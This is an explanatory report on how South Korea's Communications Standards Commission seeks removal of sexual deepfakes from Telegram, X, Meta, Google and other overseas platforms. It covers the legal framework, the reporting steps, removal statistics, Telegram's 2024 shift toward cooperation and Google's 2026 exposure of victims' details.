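# How South Korea's Communications Standards Commission Seeks Removal of Sexual Deepfakes from X, Meta, Google, Telegram and Other Overseas Platforms

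## What the KCSC is and how it asks for a deepfake to be removed

The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) is the South Korean body that reviews broadcasts and online content and asks companies to delete what it finds illegal. Sexual deepfakes have become a large part of that work. These are sexual images, videos or audio clips made or altered, usually with AI, to depict a real person without consent. Many are on foreign services such as Telegram, X, Instagram and YouTube. The KCSC cannot delete content from those services itself or fine a company that ignores its requests.

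A separate regulator, which was called the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), has the power to give orders and levy fines. Both bodies date from 2008. According to Human Rights Now, a Japanese advocacy group whose members visited the KCSC in September 2025, the KCC regulated broadcasting and telecommunications under the president, while the KCSC took over content review from two older bodies. To protect free expression, KCSC commissioners and staff work as private citizens, though they are publicly funded, and they act on content only after it has appeared.

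Both names changed in October 2025. The Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC) replaced the KCC on the first of the month, as Asia Economy's *[2025 Audit] BMCC* (2025) records under another English rendering of the name. The KCSC got a new Korean name with "media" in it and kept its English initials. (The renamed KCSC seems to have started work much later: 이데일리's *마약·도박 불법정보, ‘전자심의’로 신속 차단한다* (2026) puts its launch in July 2026.)

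The KCSC is a commission of private citizens, but its requests have legal weight inside Korea, and people can sue over them. In 서울행정법원's *2016구합62993 시정요구 처분 취소 청구의 소* (2017), Martyn Williams, a British national living in the United States, challenged the KCSC's request that nine Korean network operators block the website North Korea Tech. The Seoul Administrative Court treated the request as an administrative disposition, meaning an exercise of state power that a court can undo, and annulled it.

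### The crisis of August 2024

Sexual deepfakes became a national scandal in South Korea during 2024, after a series of cases. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025) traces the scandal from a case at Seoul National University in the first half of the year to one at Inha University in August, and then to groups of school pupils. Journalists and volunteers found Telegram chat rooms, some with thousands of members, where men swapped fakes of women they knew. *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (Gong, 2024) reports that police counted 297 deepfake sex crimes in the first seven months of 2024, compared with 180 in all of 2023, and that 74% of the suspects booked were aged 10 to 19.

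The KCSC's own count is much larger. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives the number of sexual deepfake cases that reached the commission for review:

| Year | Cases received for review |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| 2026, January to August | 17,378 |

These figures count cases received, not items removed or people depicted. A report names a web address, so one woman whose picture spreads across fifty pages could account for fifty cases. News outlets have also labelled the figures loosely. 유 (2026), in *끊이지 않는 딥페이크 성범죄물…8개월만에 작년 심의 건수 추월*, calls them cases reviewed, and Reuters' *South Korea to ask Telegram, other social media firms to help* (2024) describes the 2023 total as cases in which the commission had agreed to help.

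Some of the jump in 2024 must come from people learning where to report. According to Gong's article, the KCSC received nearly 6,500 requests from January to July. If those requests and the yearly cases count the same thing, about 70% of the year's total arrived in the last five months, after the scandal broke and the commission had begun advertising its reporting line.

The advertising was part of a plan that KCSC chairman Ryu Hee-rim announced on 28 August 2024. According to Asia Economy's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7... In Consultation with Platforms"*, counsellors would take deepfake reports on the 1377 telephone line at any time, and the commission would more than double the staff who search social networks for such material. Reuters reported that there were 70 such staff at the time. Human Rights Now visited a year later and heard of about 100 monitors, which is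 fewer than promised if both counts cover the same staff.

Ryu also wanted a standing consultative body with Telegram, Facebook, X, Instagram and YouTube, and regular face-to-face talks with companies that had no office in Korea. Ryu said the purpose was to "strongly demand voluntary regulation". None of the companies answered Reuters' request for comment. By early September, Telegram had removed 25 videos at the KCSC's request.

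### One report, step by step

Suppose a student hears from a friend that someone has turned a photo from her social media page into a sexual image and is passing it around. *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김 and 안, 2026), a guide for victims, opens with a similar case on Telegram. In this example, the image is on a foreign social network that has at least a working contact address. The steps below follow the procedure that KCSC staff described to Human Rights Now.

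The student can report the image on the KCSC's website, through a chat in the messaging app KakaoTalk, or by calling 1377. She describes what happened and gives the web address, with a screenshot if one is needed. She does not have to go to the police first, and a foreigner could use the same channels. The case might also begin without a report from her, because the monitors look for such images and the KCSC can act on what they find.

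A bureau that opened in 2019 then carries out a preliminary review. It has about 40 staff and handles 50 to 60 consultations a day. Staff may drop a case if the picture shows only someone's back or part of a body and nobody could identify the person. They do not wait for a conviction or even a suspect. KCSC staff told their visitors that fakes are not hard to recognise, since many clips put a Korean celebrity's face on a performer speaking a foreign language, and some posters label their clips as deepfakes. Police officers told the same visitors that fakes had become almost impossible to tell from real photographs. The police view seems safer to plan around. But misjudging whether footage is real matters less than one might expect, because the law on removal also covers real sexual footage filmed or shared without consent.

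If the image looks illegal, staff send the platform a voluntary removal request before any commissioner has voted. The request asks the company to delete the image under its own rules. If the company refuses, the case goes to the commissioners for a formal decision. The full commission has nine members, and Human Rights Now heard that deliberations take place almost every day. In urgent cases, the commissioners can decide online instead of at a meeting, which is called electronic deliberation.

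Once it has found the image illegal, the KCSC issues a correction request. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea* (법제처 [Ministry of Government Legislation], 2018) allows the KCSC to ask the company to delete the content, block access to it, or suspend the account of the user who posted it. The company must tell the KCSC at once what it has done. The company or the user has 15 days to object, the commission has another 15 days to rule, and nobody can object a second time. If the student's image were on a site that never replies, the KCSC would instead ask Korean internet providers to block access, which would leave the original online.

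According to Human Rights Now, the KCSC's 24-hour target covers the time from the student's report until the commission has decided and sent its request. The company then takes about another day to delete the deepfake. In August 2024 the KCSC had stated a more ambitious goal of deletion or blocking within 24 hours. The student should probably expect removal from a cooperative platform to take closer to two days, and the target does not bind foreign companies.

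KCSC staff told Human Rights Now that companies accept about 97% of voluntary requests, and that Korean companies accept nearly all of those about digital sex crimes. 박 (2026) reports in *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단* that the KCSC decided on 33,869 correction requests over digital sex crimes in the first half of 2026, 16,179 of them for deepfakes. If only the refused 3% of voluntary requests went on to a formal decision, the deepfake figure alone would imply more than half a million voluntary requests in six months, too many for a bureau of 40 people to have sent. Many cases must therefore go to a formal decision without any refusal, probably including most of those on sites that the KCSC can only block, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to how foreign platforms respond.

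After the decision, staff check whether the company has complied and give the police any information they have about the person responsible. To stop the image from being uploaded again, the KCSC also computes a hash of the file, a short digital fingerprint, and adds it to a database that it shares with internet providers and platforms. Companies that meet certain legal criteria must compare uploads with the database and block matches.

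An ordinary hash changes completely after even a slight edit to the file, so it would not match a mirrored or recoloured copy. The state's separate support centre for victims of digital sex crimes uses fingerprints based on features of the video, which survive such edits. Human Rights Now reports that the KCSC's database relies on similar technology.

Only some services have to run these checks. Koo's *'Nth Room Prevention Act' Applied to Internet Businesses* describes the KCC's decree, which is nicknamed after an earlier Telegram abuse case. The decree covers file-storage services and designated platforms where users share publicly available material, including companies with annual sales above 1 billion won. On its face, it leaves out closed chat rooms, where many of the 2024 deepfakes circulated. The KMCC's report for 2025 covered 83 companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Broadcasting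 Media Communications Commission published transparency report on illegal filming materials*. 장 (2026), in *'성 착취물' 등 불법영상 14만여 건 삭제·차단*, names Google among them, alongside the Korean companies Naver and Kakao, and reports that about 140,000 illegal items were deleted or blocked that year. That total includes secretly filmed footage and other illegal sexual material as well as deepfakes.

### The law behind a request

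A platform that receives the student's case has a legal duty separate from the KCSC's request. Under Article 22-5 of the Telecommunications Business Act, an online service must delete or block illegal sexual material without delay once it learns of it from a report, a removal request or a designated support organisation. The article covers sexual deepfakes, footage filmed or shared without consent, and sexual material involving minors. Once a KCSC request arrives, the company can hardly claim not to know about the material. If it cannot tell whether an item is illegal, it may ask the KCSC to decide, and it must act if the KCSC finds the item illegal.

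Under Article 22-6 of the *Telecommunications Business Act* (법제처), the Korea Communications Commission may impose a surcharge of up to 3% of sales on a company that "intentionally fails" to take the necessary measures. Human Rights Now writes that the KCSC imposes this penalty, which contradicts the statute. The Korea Communications Commission may also inspect a company's safeguards or order it to hand over data. The KMCC now holds these powers. Because the surcharge requires intent, it does not obviously apply to a platform that replies late or disputes whether an image is illegal.

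Human Rights Now makes the same mistake about Article 44-7 of the Network Act, the general ban on circulating illegal information online. The article allows, and in some cases requires, a regulator to order a service to stop handling such material. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Removal of Posts Containing Unlawful Information Case* (2014) identifies that regulator as the KCC. Under the 2018 decree, when a company ignores a correction request over certain kinds of illegal information, the KCSC may ask the KCC to issue an order, which suggests that the KCSC cannot issue one itself.

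Lawmakers and the KCSC have both tried to speed up takedowns in 2026. An amendment to the KCSC's founding law took effect on 19 February, and Digital Policy Alert's *Expedited content takedown procedures for illegal information* summarises it as a faster takedown procedure. Besides sexual images, it covers financial fraud and the organ trade, among other things. In August the KCSC announced an electronic deliberation unit, which according to 이데일리 will handle drugs and gambling as well as sex crimes. Deepfake cases will therefore share the fast route with many other kinds of material, and whether they move faster will depend on staffing.

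Since 7 July, the Network Act has also required social and video platforms with at least a million daily users to adopt a policy on illegal content and publish regular reports on how they handle it, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). Anyone who reports such content under the new rules must give a name and contact details, which may put off some victims.

On paper, all of this applies to foreign companies. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the *Telecommunications Business Act* includes a 2018 article that extends the act to conduct abroad if it affects users in Korea. But collecting a surcharge from a company with no Korean office or bank account is much harder, and in August 2024 the KCSC did not even have a regular channel for communicating with Telegram.

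## Telegram: from unanswered emails to a direct contact

The KCSC began asking Telegram, a messaging app with no office in South Korea, to delete content in 2019. Kim reports in *Telegram deletes 25 deepfake videos at Korea's request* that Telegram complied but never replied to confirm a deletion, so KCSC staff had to check by hand whether each item was gone.

Figures from early 2020 suggest that compliance was patchier than that. South Korea was then learning of the "Nth Room" case, in which men used numbered Telegram rooms to sell sexual footage that they had blackmailed women and girls into making. Human Rights Now puts the number of victims as high as 1,154. The KCSC started watching Telegram groups closely in mid-January, and within about five weeks it had asked the company to act on 133 of them, in 20 batches. Telegram deleted 87, or about two-thirds, as Koo reports in *KCSC Deletes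 133 Telegram Group Chats*. (The headline credits the KCSC with deleting all 133, which the article itself contradicts.)

The KCSC's subcommittee on digital sex crimes held 11 emergency meetings between 26 January and 20 February and decided to block access to the other 46, which left the chats online. Blocking a web address may also have done little to keep out members who already had the chat open in the app. The largest of the groups that the KCSC acted against had up to 20,000 members sharing around 10,000 items, and some groups shared victims' names, contact details and identity cards.

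Telegram was already deleting material at the KCSC's request well before the 2024 crisis. But it left a lot up, and the KCSC had to check for itself which chat rooms remained.

### September 2024

In its plan of 28 August 2024, the KCSC promised direct talks with foreign platforms. On 1 September it sent Telegram an urgent request to delete 25 videos, and on 3 September a Telegram representative for East Asia replied by email that all 25 had been removed.

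The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram deletes 25 urgent removal requests from KCSC... Also conveys an apology* quotes the email as the KCSC relayed it. The representative wrote that Telegram had learned from media reports that the Korean authorities were having difficulty with illegal content on its platform. In Kim's account, Telegram also maintained that it had been following the KCSC's requests diligently. Both statements could be true if the requests had been going to a general complaints inbox, but neither side has said so. Telegram regretted the situation and apologised "if there was any misunderstanding between both parties", a narrower apology than the one in the headline of The Korea Times' *Telegram apologizes for handling of deepfake porn content in Korea* (2024).

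More usefully, the email gave the KCSC a new address for its exclusive use. The KCSC expected to use it to find out immediately whether Telegram had deleted a reported item.

The Asia Business Daily's *Changed Telegram Meets with Korea Communications Standards Commission* reports that from 3 to 25 September the KCSC asked Telegram to remove 148 items, and Telegram deleted all of them. The slowest removal took 36 hours, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Telegram cooperates with S. Korea deepfake porn crackdown*. It is unclear whether the 148 items include the first 25 videos. A KCSC official described them as requests made since 3 September, which would exclude those videos, but The Korea Times (2024) counts removals since that date, which might include them. Either way, the number is small compared with the average of nearly 2,000 sexual deepfake cases a month that the KCSC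 received across all services that year.

The two sides met in person on Friday 27 September, and The Asia Business Daily adds that the talks ran into a second day. KCSC chairman Ryu Hee-rim announced the results at a press conference on 30 September, and the KCSC presented the meeting as Telegram's first with any South Korean government agency. Lee Dong-soo, the head of the KCSC's digital sex crime bureau, would say only that Telegram had sent a high-ranking official, and kept the location secret too. According to the KCSC, Telegram promised to:

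- apply a zero-tolerance policy to illegal content, and promptly delete or block what the KCSC reports;
- cooperate on obscenity, prostitution, drugs and gambling as well as sexual deepfakes;
- consult the police and the KCC on its own initiative;
- set up an additional hotline with staff whom the KCSC could always reach;
- hold regular working-level consultations with the KCSC.

The KCSC is the only source for every promise on that list, the wording of the apology, the record of 148 deletions out of 148 requests, and the 36-hour maximum. Telegram did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment, and since the KCSC would not name the official, reporters could not easily check what that person had agreed to. The KCSC also had a reason to present the talks as a success, because it had announced a month earlier that it would seek them. The removal figures still deserve more trust than the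 promises, because KCSC staff could check whether each item was gone.

Lee Dong-soo said the KCSC could now reach Telegram by email, mobile phone and video call. The two sides had not set a date for a second meeting.

### What moved Telegram

French authorities arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, in August 2024 over allegations that he had let crime spread on the platform. At the end of that month, Seoul police began a preliminary inquiry to decide whether to open a formal case against Telegram, as a company, for abetting deepfake sex crimes. Woo Jong-soo, the head of the National Office of Investigation, announced the inquiry on 2 September, the day before Telegram's email, and cited France as the precedent (The Korea Times, 2024). *South Korean police launch preliminary probe into Telegram* (Lee, 2024) reported that investigators also planned to seek a joint investigation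 with France and Interpol.

The KCSC also tried to use the French case. Ryu said the commission had asked the French authorities for urgent cooperation, but did not explain what it had asked them to do.

Kim Seung-joo, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told AFP that Durov's arrest could explain Telegram's "sudden move". Kim added that the move might hurt the company, which had marketed itself as a service that never cooperates with any government. The timing fits Kim's explanation, but it fits a response to the Korean police inquiry almost as well.

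Telegram's changes outside Korea suggest that the arrest was the larger cause. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against online child abuse material, reports in *Telegram U-turns and joins child safety scheme* that four months after the arrest, Telegram joined a child safety scheme it had previously stayed out of. *Telegram increases cooperation with Korean police in criminal investigations* (Choi, 2025) reports that Telegram also revised its privacy policy and its procedures for working with police forces worldwide. An inquiry in Seoul can hardly explain all of these changes. But the arrest does not explain why Telegram apologised to the KCSC in particular on 3 September. The urgent request two days earlier, the press coverage and the police announcement probably contributed more to the apology.

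The KCC intervened too late to have influenced the events of September. On 7 November it contacted Telegram and told it to appoint a youth protection officer and supply information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Communications Commission investigation into distribution of deepfake sexual abuse materials*. Twelve days later the KCC announced that Telegram had complied. Telegram had also opened an email account as a hotline for the KCC, as The Korea Times' *Telegram designates child protection officer to respond to sexually exploitative materials* (2024) reports.

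The KCC gave no details about the officer, so it is hard to say whether the appointment changed anything for victims. It was an easy concession for Telegram, and it came just after the government announced plans for stricter regulation of platforms. Kim Tae-kyu, the KCC's acting chief, said Telegram had a large user base in Korea and would need to build trust to keep growing there.

### Whether the cooperation lasted

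In December 2024 the KCSC added Telegram to its list of foreign partner platforms. The Korea Times' *Korea puts Telegram on list of partners in responding to illicit content* (2024) reports that the list then had 12 names, including Google, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

Human Rights Now gives a different date for the start of direct contact. It says the KCSC was writing to about 100 countries for information about Telegram in the summer of 2025 when the company got in touch, and that a hotline followed. That cannot be the first hotline, because Telangana Today's *Telegram pledges zero-tolerance policy against deepfake pornography* (2024) describes one that opened in September 2024, and The Korea Times gave the same month in its November 2024 report on the youth protection officer.

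Most likely, Human Rights Now has the year wrong. Its account, in which the KCSC appealed to foreign governments and Telegram then made contact, closely matches events in late summer 2024. Alternatively, the additional hotline promised at the September meeting may not have opened until 2025.

The word "hotline" may explain some of the confusion. On 3 September 2024, the KCSC had its dedicated email address but was still asking for a hotline. By the end of the month, Lee Dong-soo was counting 148 requests "since securing the hotline", starting from 3 September, so the first hotline was probably just the email address.

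The contact seems to have lasted through its first year. KCSC staff told Human Rights Now in September 2025 that they were dealing with Telegram directly, and that the company now gave the police information when it confirmed illegal content. The state's central support centre for victims, which sends its own removal requests, also described its relationship with Telegram as cooperative. Police reported in June 2025 that Telegram had answered more than 95% of their requests for investigative data since October 2024, though handing over a user's details does not necessarily mean deleting that user's posts.

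It is harder to establish whether Telegram still deletes everything the KCSC reports to it. For the first half of 2026, 박 reports 18,643 voluntary measures by companies against illegal sexual material, nearly twice the figure for the year before. That total covers every company that works with the KCSC, with no separate figure for Telegram. The increase could have come largely from other services, or from the KCSC sending more requests.

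Telegram's own figures do not settle the question either, because they are worldwide and cover many kinds of violation. Its moderation overview, *텔레그램 관리 개요* (2026), counts about 16.8 million groups and channels blocked in 2026, including some 240,000 for child abuse material. The figures also have not satisfied regulators elsewhere. In April 2026, Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation into whether Telegram was doing enough to prevent the sharing of child abuse material (Ofcom, 2026).

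### Rooms that the KCSC cannot see

A perfect response rate covers only the items that the KCSC asked Telegram to delete, and the KCSC has to know where an item is before it can ask. Anyone with the link can open a public Telegram channel, so the KCSC's monitors can find the channel and include its address in a request. Only people with an invitation can join a private group, and outsiders cannot see what its members post.

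The KCSC therefore depends on someone in the chat room to reveal the deepfakes, but most people who join a room to trade them have good reason to keep quiet. The victim in 김 and 안's guide could report the deepfakes only because a friend tipped her off. Without her report, the KCSC would have had nothing to send to Telegram.

Seoul's municipal support centre uses an AI program to search for victims' images around the clock, but its staff told Human Rights Now that AI monitoring is difficult on Telegram, so five people monitor it manually. Telegram says it combines user reports with machine learning and automatically compares public images with a database of known child abuse material. That comparison would probably miss a newly made fake of an adult woman in a private group, because the image would be neither public nor in the database.

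The law lets police work undercover, which gives them a way into closed rooms that ordinary monitoring lacks. Human Rights Now counts 699 undercover operations against digital sex crimes from September 2021 to June 2025, which led to 1,980 arrests. Until 2025, police could use these methods only when the victims were minors, but an amendment extended them to cases with adult victims.

Police can also pass what they find to the KCSC. Lee Dong-soo explained in 2024 that officers enter a case into a shared system, and KCSC staff, who are on duty at all hours, check it and immediately ask Telegram to delete or block the material. This is probably the best chance of removing a fake from a private group when no member reports it. But police have to find the group first, and an operation designed to catch offenders may not quickly find one person's picture.

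Prosecutors were still bringing such cases in 2026. Seoul Shinmun's *"여친은 공공재"… 연인 사진으로 음란물 만든 그놈들* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a man in his twenties, accusing him of posting a former partner's photos in a Telegram chat room and ordering deepfakes of her 19 times. They also say he used a hacking app to get photos, made threats and spread the images.

Some offenders have left Telegram for other apps. The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (2025) names Signal, SimpleX Chat and Viber, and reports that Korean investigators struggle to get help from the companies behind them. Even with a willing contact at Signal, the KCSC would have a harder time getting images removed than it does with Telegram, because Signal's end-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it. The company could not look for a reported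 image in a chat and delete it.

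## X, Meta and Google: letters, meetings, fines and a data leak

Google, Meta, X and TikTok are easier for the KCSC to reach than Telegram because they have Korean offices. Before the 2024 crisis, the commission had already sent staff to Tumblr in 2018 and to Google's headquarters in 2019 to ask them to delete illegally filmed sexual footage, according to Koo's *KCSC Plans Visit to Overseas SNS Headquarters*. The KCSC believed that face-to-face talks got more originals deleted than letters or video calls, and it planned to visit Discord once the pandemic eased.

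Two figures from the spring of 2020 show very different rates of compliance by foreign services. Koo reports that from 2016 to February 2020 the KCSC reviewed 85,818 items of sex-crime material on these services. The companies deleted 27,159 of them, or 32%. The KCSC blocked access to the rest, which people could still reach with circumvention software. Four weeks later, the KCSC announced that five large services had acted on 6,982 of its 8,288 requests in the first quarter of 2020, or 84%, Koo reports in *16% of Illegal and Harmful Information on YouTube, Instagram, Facebook*.

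The 32% figure covers only sex-crime material, includes services such as Telegram and Discord, and counts only deletions. The 84% figure covers everything the KCSC considered illegal or harmful, including rumours about COVID-19 and distorted accounts of the May 18 Democratic Movement of 1980, and also counts blocking as a success. Neither figure is the rate at which the big platforms deleted sexual images.

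The second figure does at least come with a breakdown by service:

| Service | Requests, January to March 2020 | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 4,348 | 74.4% |
| Instagram | 2,661 | over 90% |
| Facebook | 648 | over 90% |
| YouTube | 436 | 83.3% |
| Google | 195 | over 90% |

On these numbers, Twitter accounted for about 1,100 of the 1,306 unsuccessful requests. That may be a poor measure of how it handled sexual images, because the KCSC complained specifically about posts on history and the pandemic, some of which Twitter may have regarded as lawful speech.

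### Meetings and pledges

KCSC chairman Ryu Hee-rim already knew Google's executives when the deepfake crisis began. The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC Holds Meeting with Google Vice President* announced a meeting in Seoul in September 2023 with Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs, mainly about fake news. The same newspaper's *KCSC Collaborates with Google and Meta* reported that the KCSC met both companies that November to discuss investment ads that impersonated celebrities and video thumbnails that used people's faces without permission.

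Ryu and Erickson met again in Washington in May 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Google "Remove Illegal and Harmful Korean YouTube Content as Quickly as Possible"* reports that Erickson promised Google would promptly delete or block illegal and harmful YouTube content in Korea. Ryu objected that YouTube had taken ten hours to remove a video of a murder in Busan. Blue Roof Politics' *KCSC Head Bangs Desk at Google* relays reports that Ryu banged on a desk and screamed at Erickson, and later bragged to KCSC officials that he had wanted to frighten Google. The pledge would cover sexual deepfakes on YouTube, although the dispute was about the murder video.

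After the scandal broke, Lee Dong-soo told a National Assembly forum on 5 September 2024 that the KCSC was preparing letters to 11 global operators and a meeting with them in October. Heo Wook, a vice president of Meta Korea, told the forum that Meta was already "sufficiently deleting" sexual crime videos and images. Heo also said Meta put watermarks on AI-generated images even in countries that did not require them. The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC to Discuss Measures Against Deepfake Sex Crimes with Global Platforms* gives no removal figures from Heo to support the claim about deletion. A watermark from Meta's own image generator would also not appear on a fake made with another company's tool.

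Lee Hae-won, a law professor at Kangwon National University, wanted platforms to look for sexual deepfakes themselves instead of waiting for victims to report them. The KCSC could not require that through letters and meetings.

It is unclear whether the October meeting took place. The government's plan of 6 November 2024 said the KCSC had still to set up consultation channels with global platforms, and the only KCSC result it listed was the hotline and talks with Telegram in September. If the other companies had agreed to anything in October, the plan would probably have mentioned it. The Asia Business Daily's *Platforms Face Fines for Failing to Block Distribution of Deepfake Crime Content* does not mention a signed agreement either. Google and Meta's services were on the KCSC's partner list by December, but the public record of these relationships consists of letters, meetings and pledges.

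### X: a small fine and a request about Grok

The KCC imposed the first sanctions after the crisis in February 2025, when it fined X 15 million won (about $10,000) for breaking the Telecommunications Business Act's rules against the spread of illegal material such as sexual exploitation videos. MLex's *X, Google, Meta sanctioned for content-moderation violations in South Korea* (2025) reports that the KCC had carried out on-site inspections. The KCC also issued corrective orders to Google, Meta and the Korean company Naver, and gave Pinterest administrative guidance, a milder measure.

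*Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases* (Kim, 2026) describes the orders and guidance of 2025 as responses to missing technical measures. A platform could delete every image the KCSC reported and still break the rules by failing to check new uploads, so the sanctions do not show that any of the companies had refused a KCSC request. According to Kim, every company under an order or guidance has since made the required changes, but this may not include X, which received a fine.

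The fine was too small to matter much to a company of X's size. The 3% surcharge would be a more serious threat, but it applies only to intentional failures.

In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that is available on X, to make sexual images of others without their consent. On 14 January the KMCC, the KCC's successor, asked X for stronger safeguards and tighter limits on minors' access, and asked where Grok's training data came from, how it filtered content and who was accountable for the service in Korea, according to AJP's *Korea moves fast on Grok as global deepfake backlash grows*. Shin Yoon-jae, a deputy director at the KMCC, said the regulator had also requested concrete plans to stop AI-generated images and videos from spreading.

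This request differed from the KCSC's correction requests, which deal with images already posted and have to be repeated when a new one appears. A safeguard in Grok could prevent thousands of such images from being made.

The KMCC had a weaker legal basis than its demands suggest. IANS's *South Korea Asks Social Media Platform X To Safeguard Minors* (2026) reports that the regulator relied on a rule requiring large social networks to appoint an officer for the protection of minors and submit an annual report. X might meet that duty by keeping teenagers away from Grok, even if adults kept making fakes of adult women. The KMCC also reminded X that making, sharing or even saving a sexual deepfake without consent is a crime in Korea, but that law punishes the user. Shin said the KMCC was still preparing legislation on safety standards for generative AI. Neither AJP nor IANS reports a reply from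 X to the Korean request. Britain's regulator had already opened a formal investigation into X over Grok.

### Meta: hidden in Korea or deleted?

Meta publishes figures on content that it restricts in particular countries because of local law. Its *South Korea* page, which runs to December 2025, mentions more than 750 items that the KCSC reported, but these concerned regulated goods and suspected financial fraud. Meta counts illegally filmed sexual content separately, under the Telecommunications Business Act. It says that most restrictions under that act were automatic, with its systems matching an item to a hash from the KCSC and restricting it in South Korea.

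The hash database works on Meta's services, so victims don't have to find and report each copy. But an item restricted in one country stays visible in others. If a fake is restricted in South Korea, for example, a former classmate of the victim could still open it in Los Angeles.

Meta's page covers only restrictions based on local law. A voluntary removal request asks Meta to delete a deepfake worldwide for breaking Meta's own rules, and such a deletion would not belong in these figures. The figures are therefore a poor test of Heo's 2024 claim that Meta was deleting enough.

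The rates that KCSC staff gave Human Rights Now have the same ambiguity. Staff gave rates of 97% for voluntary requests overall and 90% for Instagram and the video site FC2. The 90% figure appears to measure blocking, so it should not be read as the share of deepfakes that Instagram deletes, or as evidence that Instagram does slightly worse than average.

### Google: Search and YouTube

Google receives requests about both YouTube and Google Search. It can delete a fake from YouTube, which hosts videos, but Search only links to pages that other people run. Removing a search result makes the image much harder to find, particularly for someone who searches for the victim's name, though the image stays on the original page. Google's Korean transparency report for 2023 covers both services and lists altered sexual images among the illegal content Google must deal with.

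Google, Meta, Naver and other companies deleted about 180,000 illegal items in 2024, according to their filings in Korea. That was more than twice as many as in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *180,000 Illegal Recordings Deleted by Naver, Kakao, and Google Last Year*. In 2025 the companies received 185,662 reports and deleted about 140,000 items, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Kim. Many of the reports that did not lead to a deletion were duplicates, or concerned posts that were already gone or were not illegal.

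The KMCC credited the drop to better prevention, and said that companies had stopped more than a million uploads in advance. That may be part of the explanation, but a simpler one is that 2024 was exceptional. Reports to the companies also fell by 18% in 2025, and the number of deepfake cases reaching the KCSC fell by almost a third that year before rising again in 2026.

### The leak of victims' details

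To get an image removed, a victim or a support organisation may have to tell Google who the victim is and what happened to her. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that Google had been passing removal requests to an outside research project, which had published some of them with victims' details included. *Korea's Gender Ministry mulls legal action against Google* (Park Yuna, 2026) reports that these details included names, workplaces, schools, phone numbers and accounts of the harm the victims had suffered.

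The Ministry of Gender Equality and Family learned of the exposure on 25 August, and only because a news organisation asked about it, according to *언론사 문의 때까지 '구글 성범죄 피해정보 유출' 파악 못한 정부* (이, 2026). The KCSC found out the next day. It asked Google and the outside site to delete the material and began an emergency review.

ZDNet Korea's *구글서 디지털성범죄 피해정보 유출* (2026) reports that the commission sought the deletion of 42 posts from the site. For the 16 that the ministry had submitted, it requested deletion before the formal review and then called for access blocking. It also told Google to remove related search results. Some of the posts concerned material that the commission itself had earlier asked Google to delete, so its requests had apparently ended up on the site as well.

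The ministry met Google Korea's executives on 5 September and the company's Asia-Pacific representatives two days later. The site hid all removal requests from Korean individuals and support organisations at around 1 a.m. on 7 September, nearly two weeks after the discovery.

The number of victims is still uncertain. Park Yuna reports that about 200 posts had been removed or blocked by 9 September, 15 of them with identifying information. Two days later, officials cited about 20 records that could identify someone. Jung (2026) explains in *Korea demands years of Google records over sex-crime victim data exposure* that some links appeared more than once, so 20 records does not mean 20 people. The KCSC's figure of 42 posts counts deletion requests and may include posts that named nobody.

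Google apologised on 9 September in a statement from Amanda Storey, a vice president for trust and safety, as 이데일리's *구글, 디지털 성범죄 피해자 정보 노출* (2026) reports. Google described the exposure as unintended and said the affected notices had been permanently deleted from the site's servers, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026). In a letter the ministry received the same day, Google promised not to share materials from future Korean removal requests with outsiders.

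Won Min-kyung, the gender equality minister, refused to let Google treat the leak as "a simple system error". Her ministry demanded to know whether similar cases had occurred since 2018, and considered a criminal complaint. Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, sought to find out whether Google had been handing over requests routinely or whether a person or a system had made a mistake. A routine practice could have exposed many more people over the years. The KMCC began checking what other platforms had given to the same site, according to HuffPost Korea's *구글 '디지털 성범죄 피해 정보 유출' 사건에 정부 한목소리* (2026).

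The KCSC's correction requests can contain victims' personal details, and it sends them to many companies besides Google. It therefore told 12 overseas operators, including Google, Meta, X and TikTok, not to share or publish what it sends them and to set up separate protections for it. It told Cloudflare, an American company that helps websites deliver their pages, the same thing and alerted international hotline networks. Ko Kwang-heon, who now chairs the KCSC, called the leak a very grave matter. The commission could also reduce the risk by including less information about the victim in each request.

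Google's promise also makes it harder for the public to see what governments and companies are taking down, which is partly why outside researchers collect removal requests. That scrutiny has some value in Korea, where a court has already overturned one of the KCSC's blocking decisions. As Jung describes it, the promise covers all future removal requests from Korea, which would include requests about political speech as well as those from victims. Google could have protected victims by withholding only sex-crime requests.

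In October lawmakers objected that Google let American users report anonymously but not Korean users, and that people had to click through several steps to learn that their personal information might go to outsiders, according to 송 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "구글, 성범죄 피해자 정보 유출·신고 절차도 허술…익명 신고도 불가"*. 이데일리's *불법촬영물 삭제 요청도 '복잡'* (2026) reports similar criticism that the removal procedure was complicated. For a victim deciding whether to contact Google directly, these details probably matter more than the company's apology.

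### New duties in July 2026

The revised Network Act, which took effect on 7 July 2026, gives the KMCC another way to put pressure on the same companies. The next day, the KMCC designated four foreign platforms (Google, Meta, X and TikTok) and four Korean ones (Naver, Kakao, Nate and DC Inside) under the act. MLex had not listed TikTok among the companies sanctioned in 2025. Designated platforms must remove unlawful content and meet reporting and transparency duties. If a platform fails to remove such content, the KMCC can issue a corrective order, and a company that refuses without good reason can face criminal penalties, as Park Ji-won (2026) reports in *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law*.

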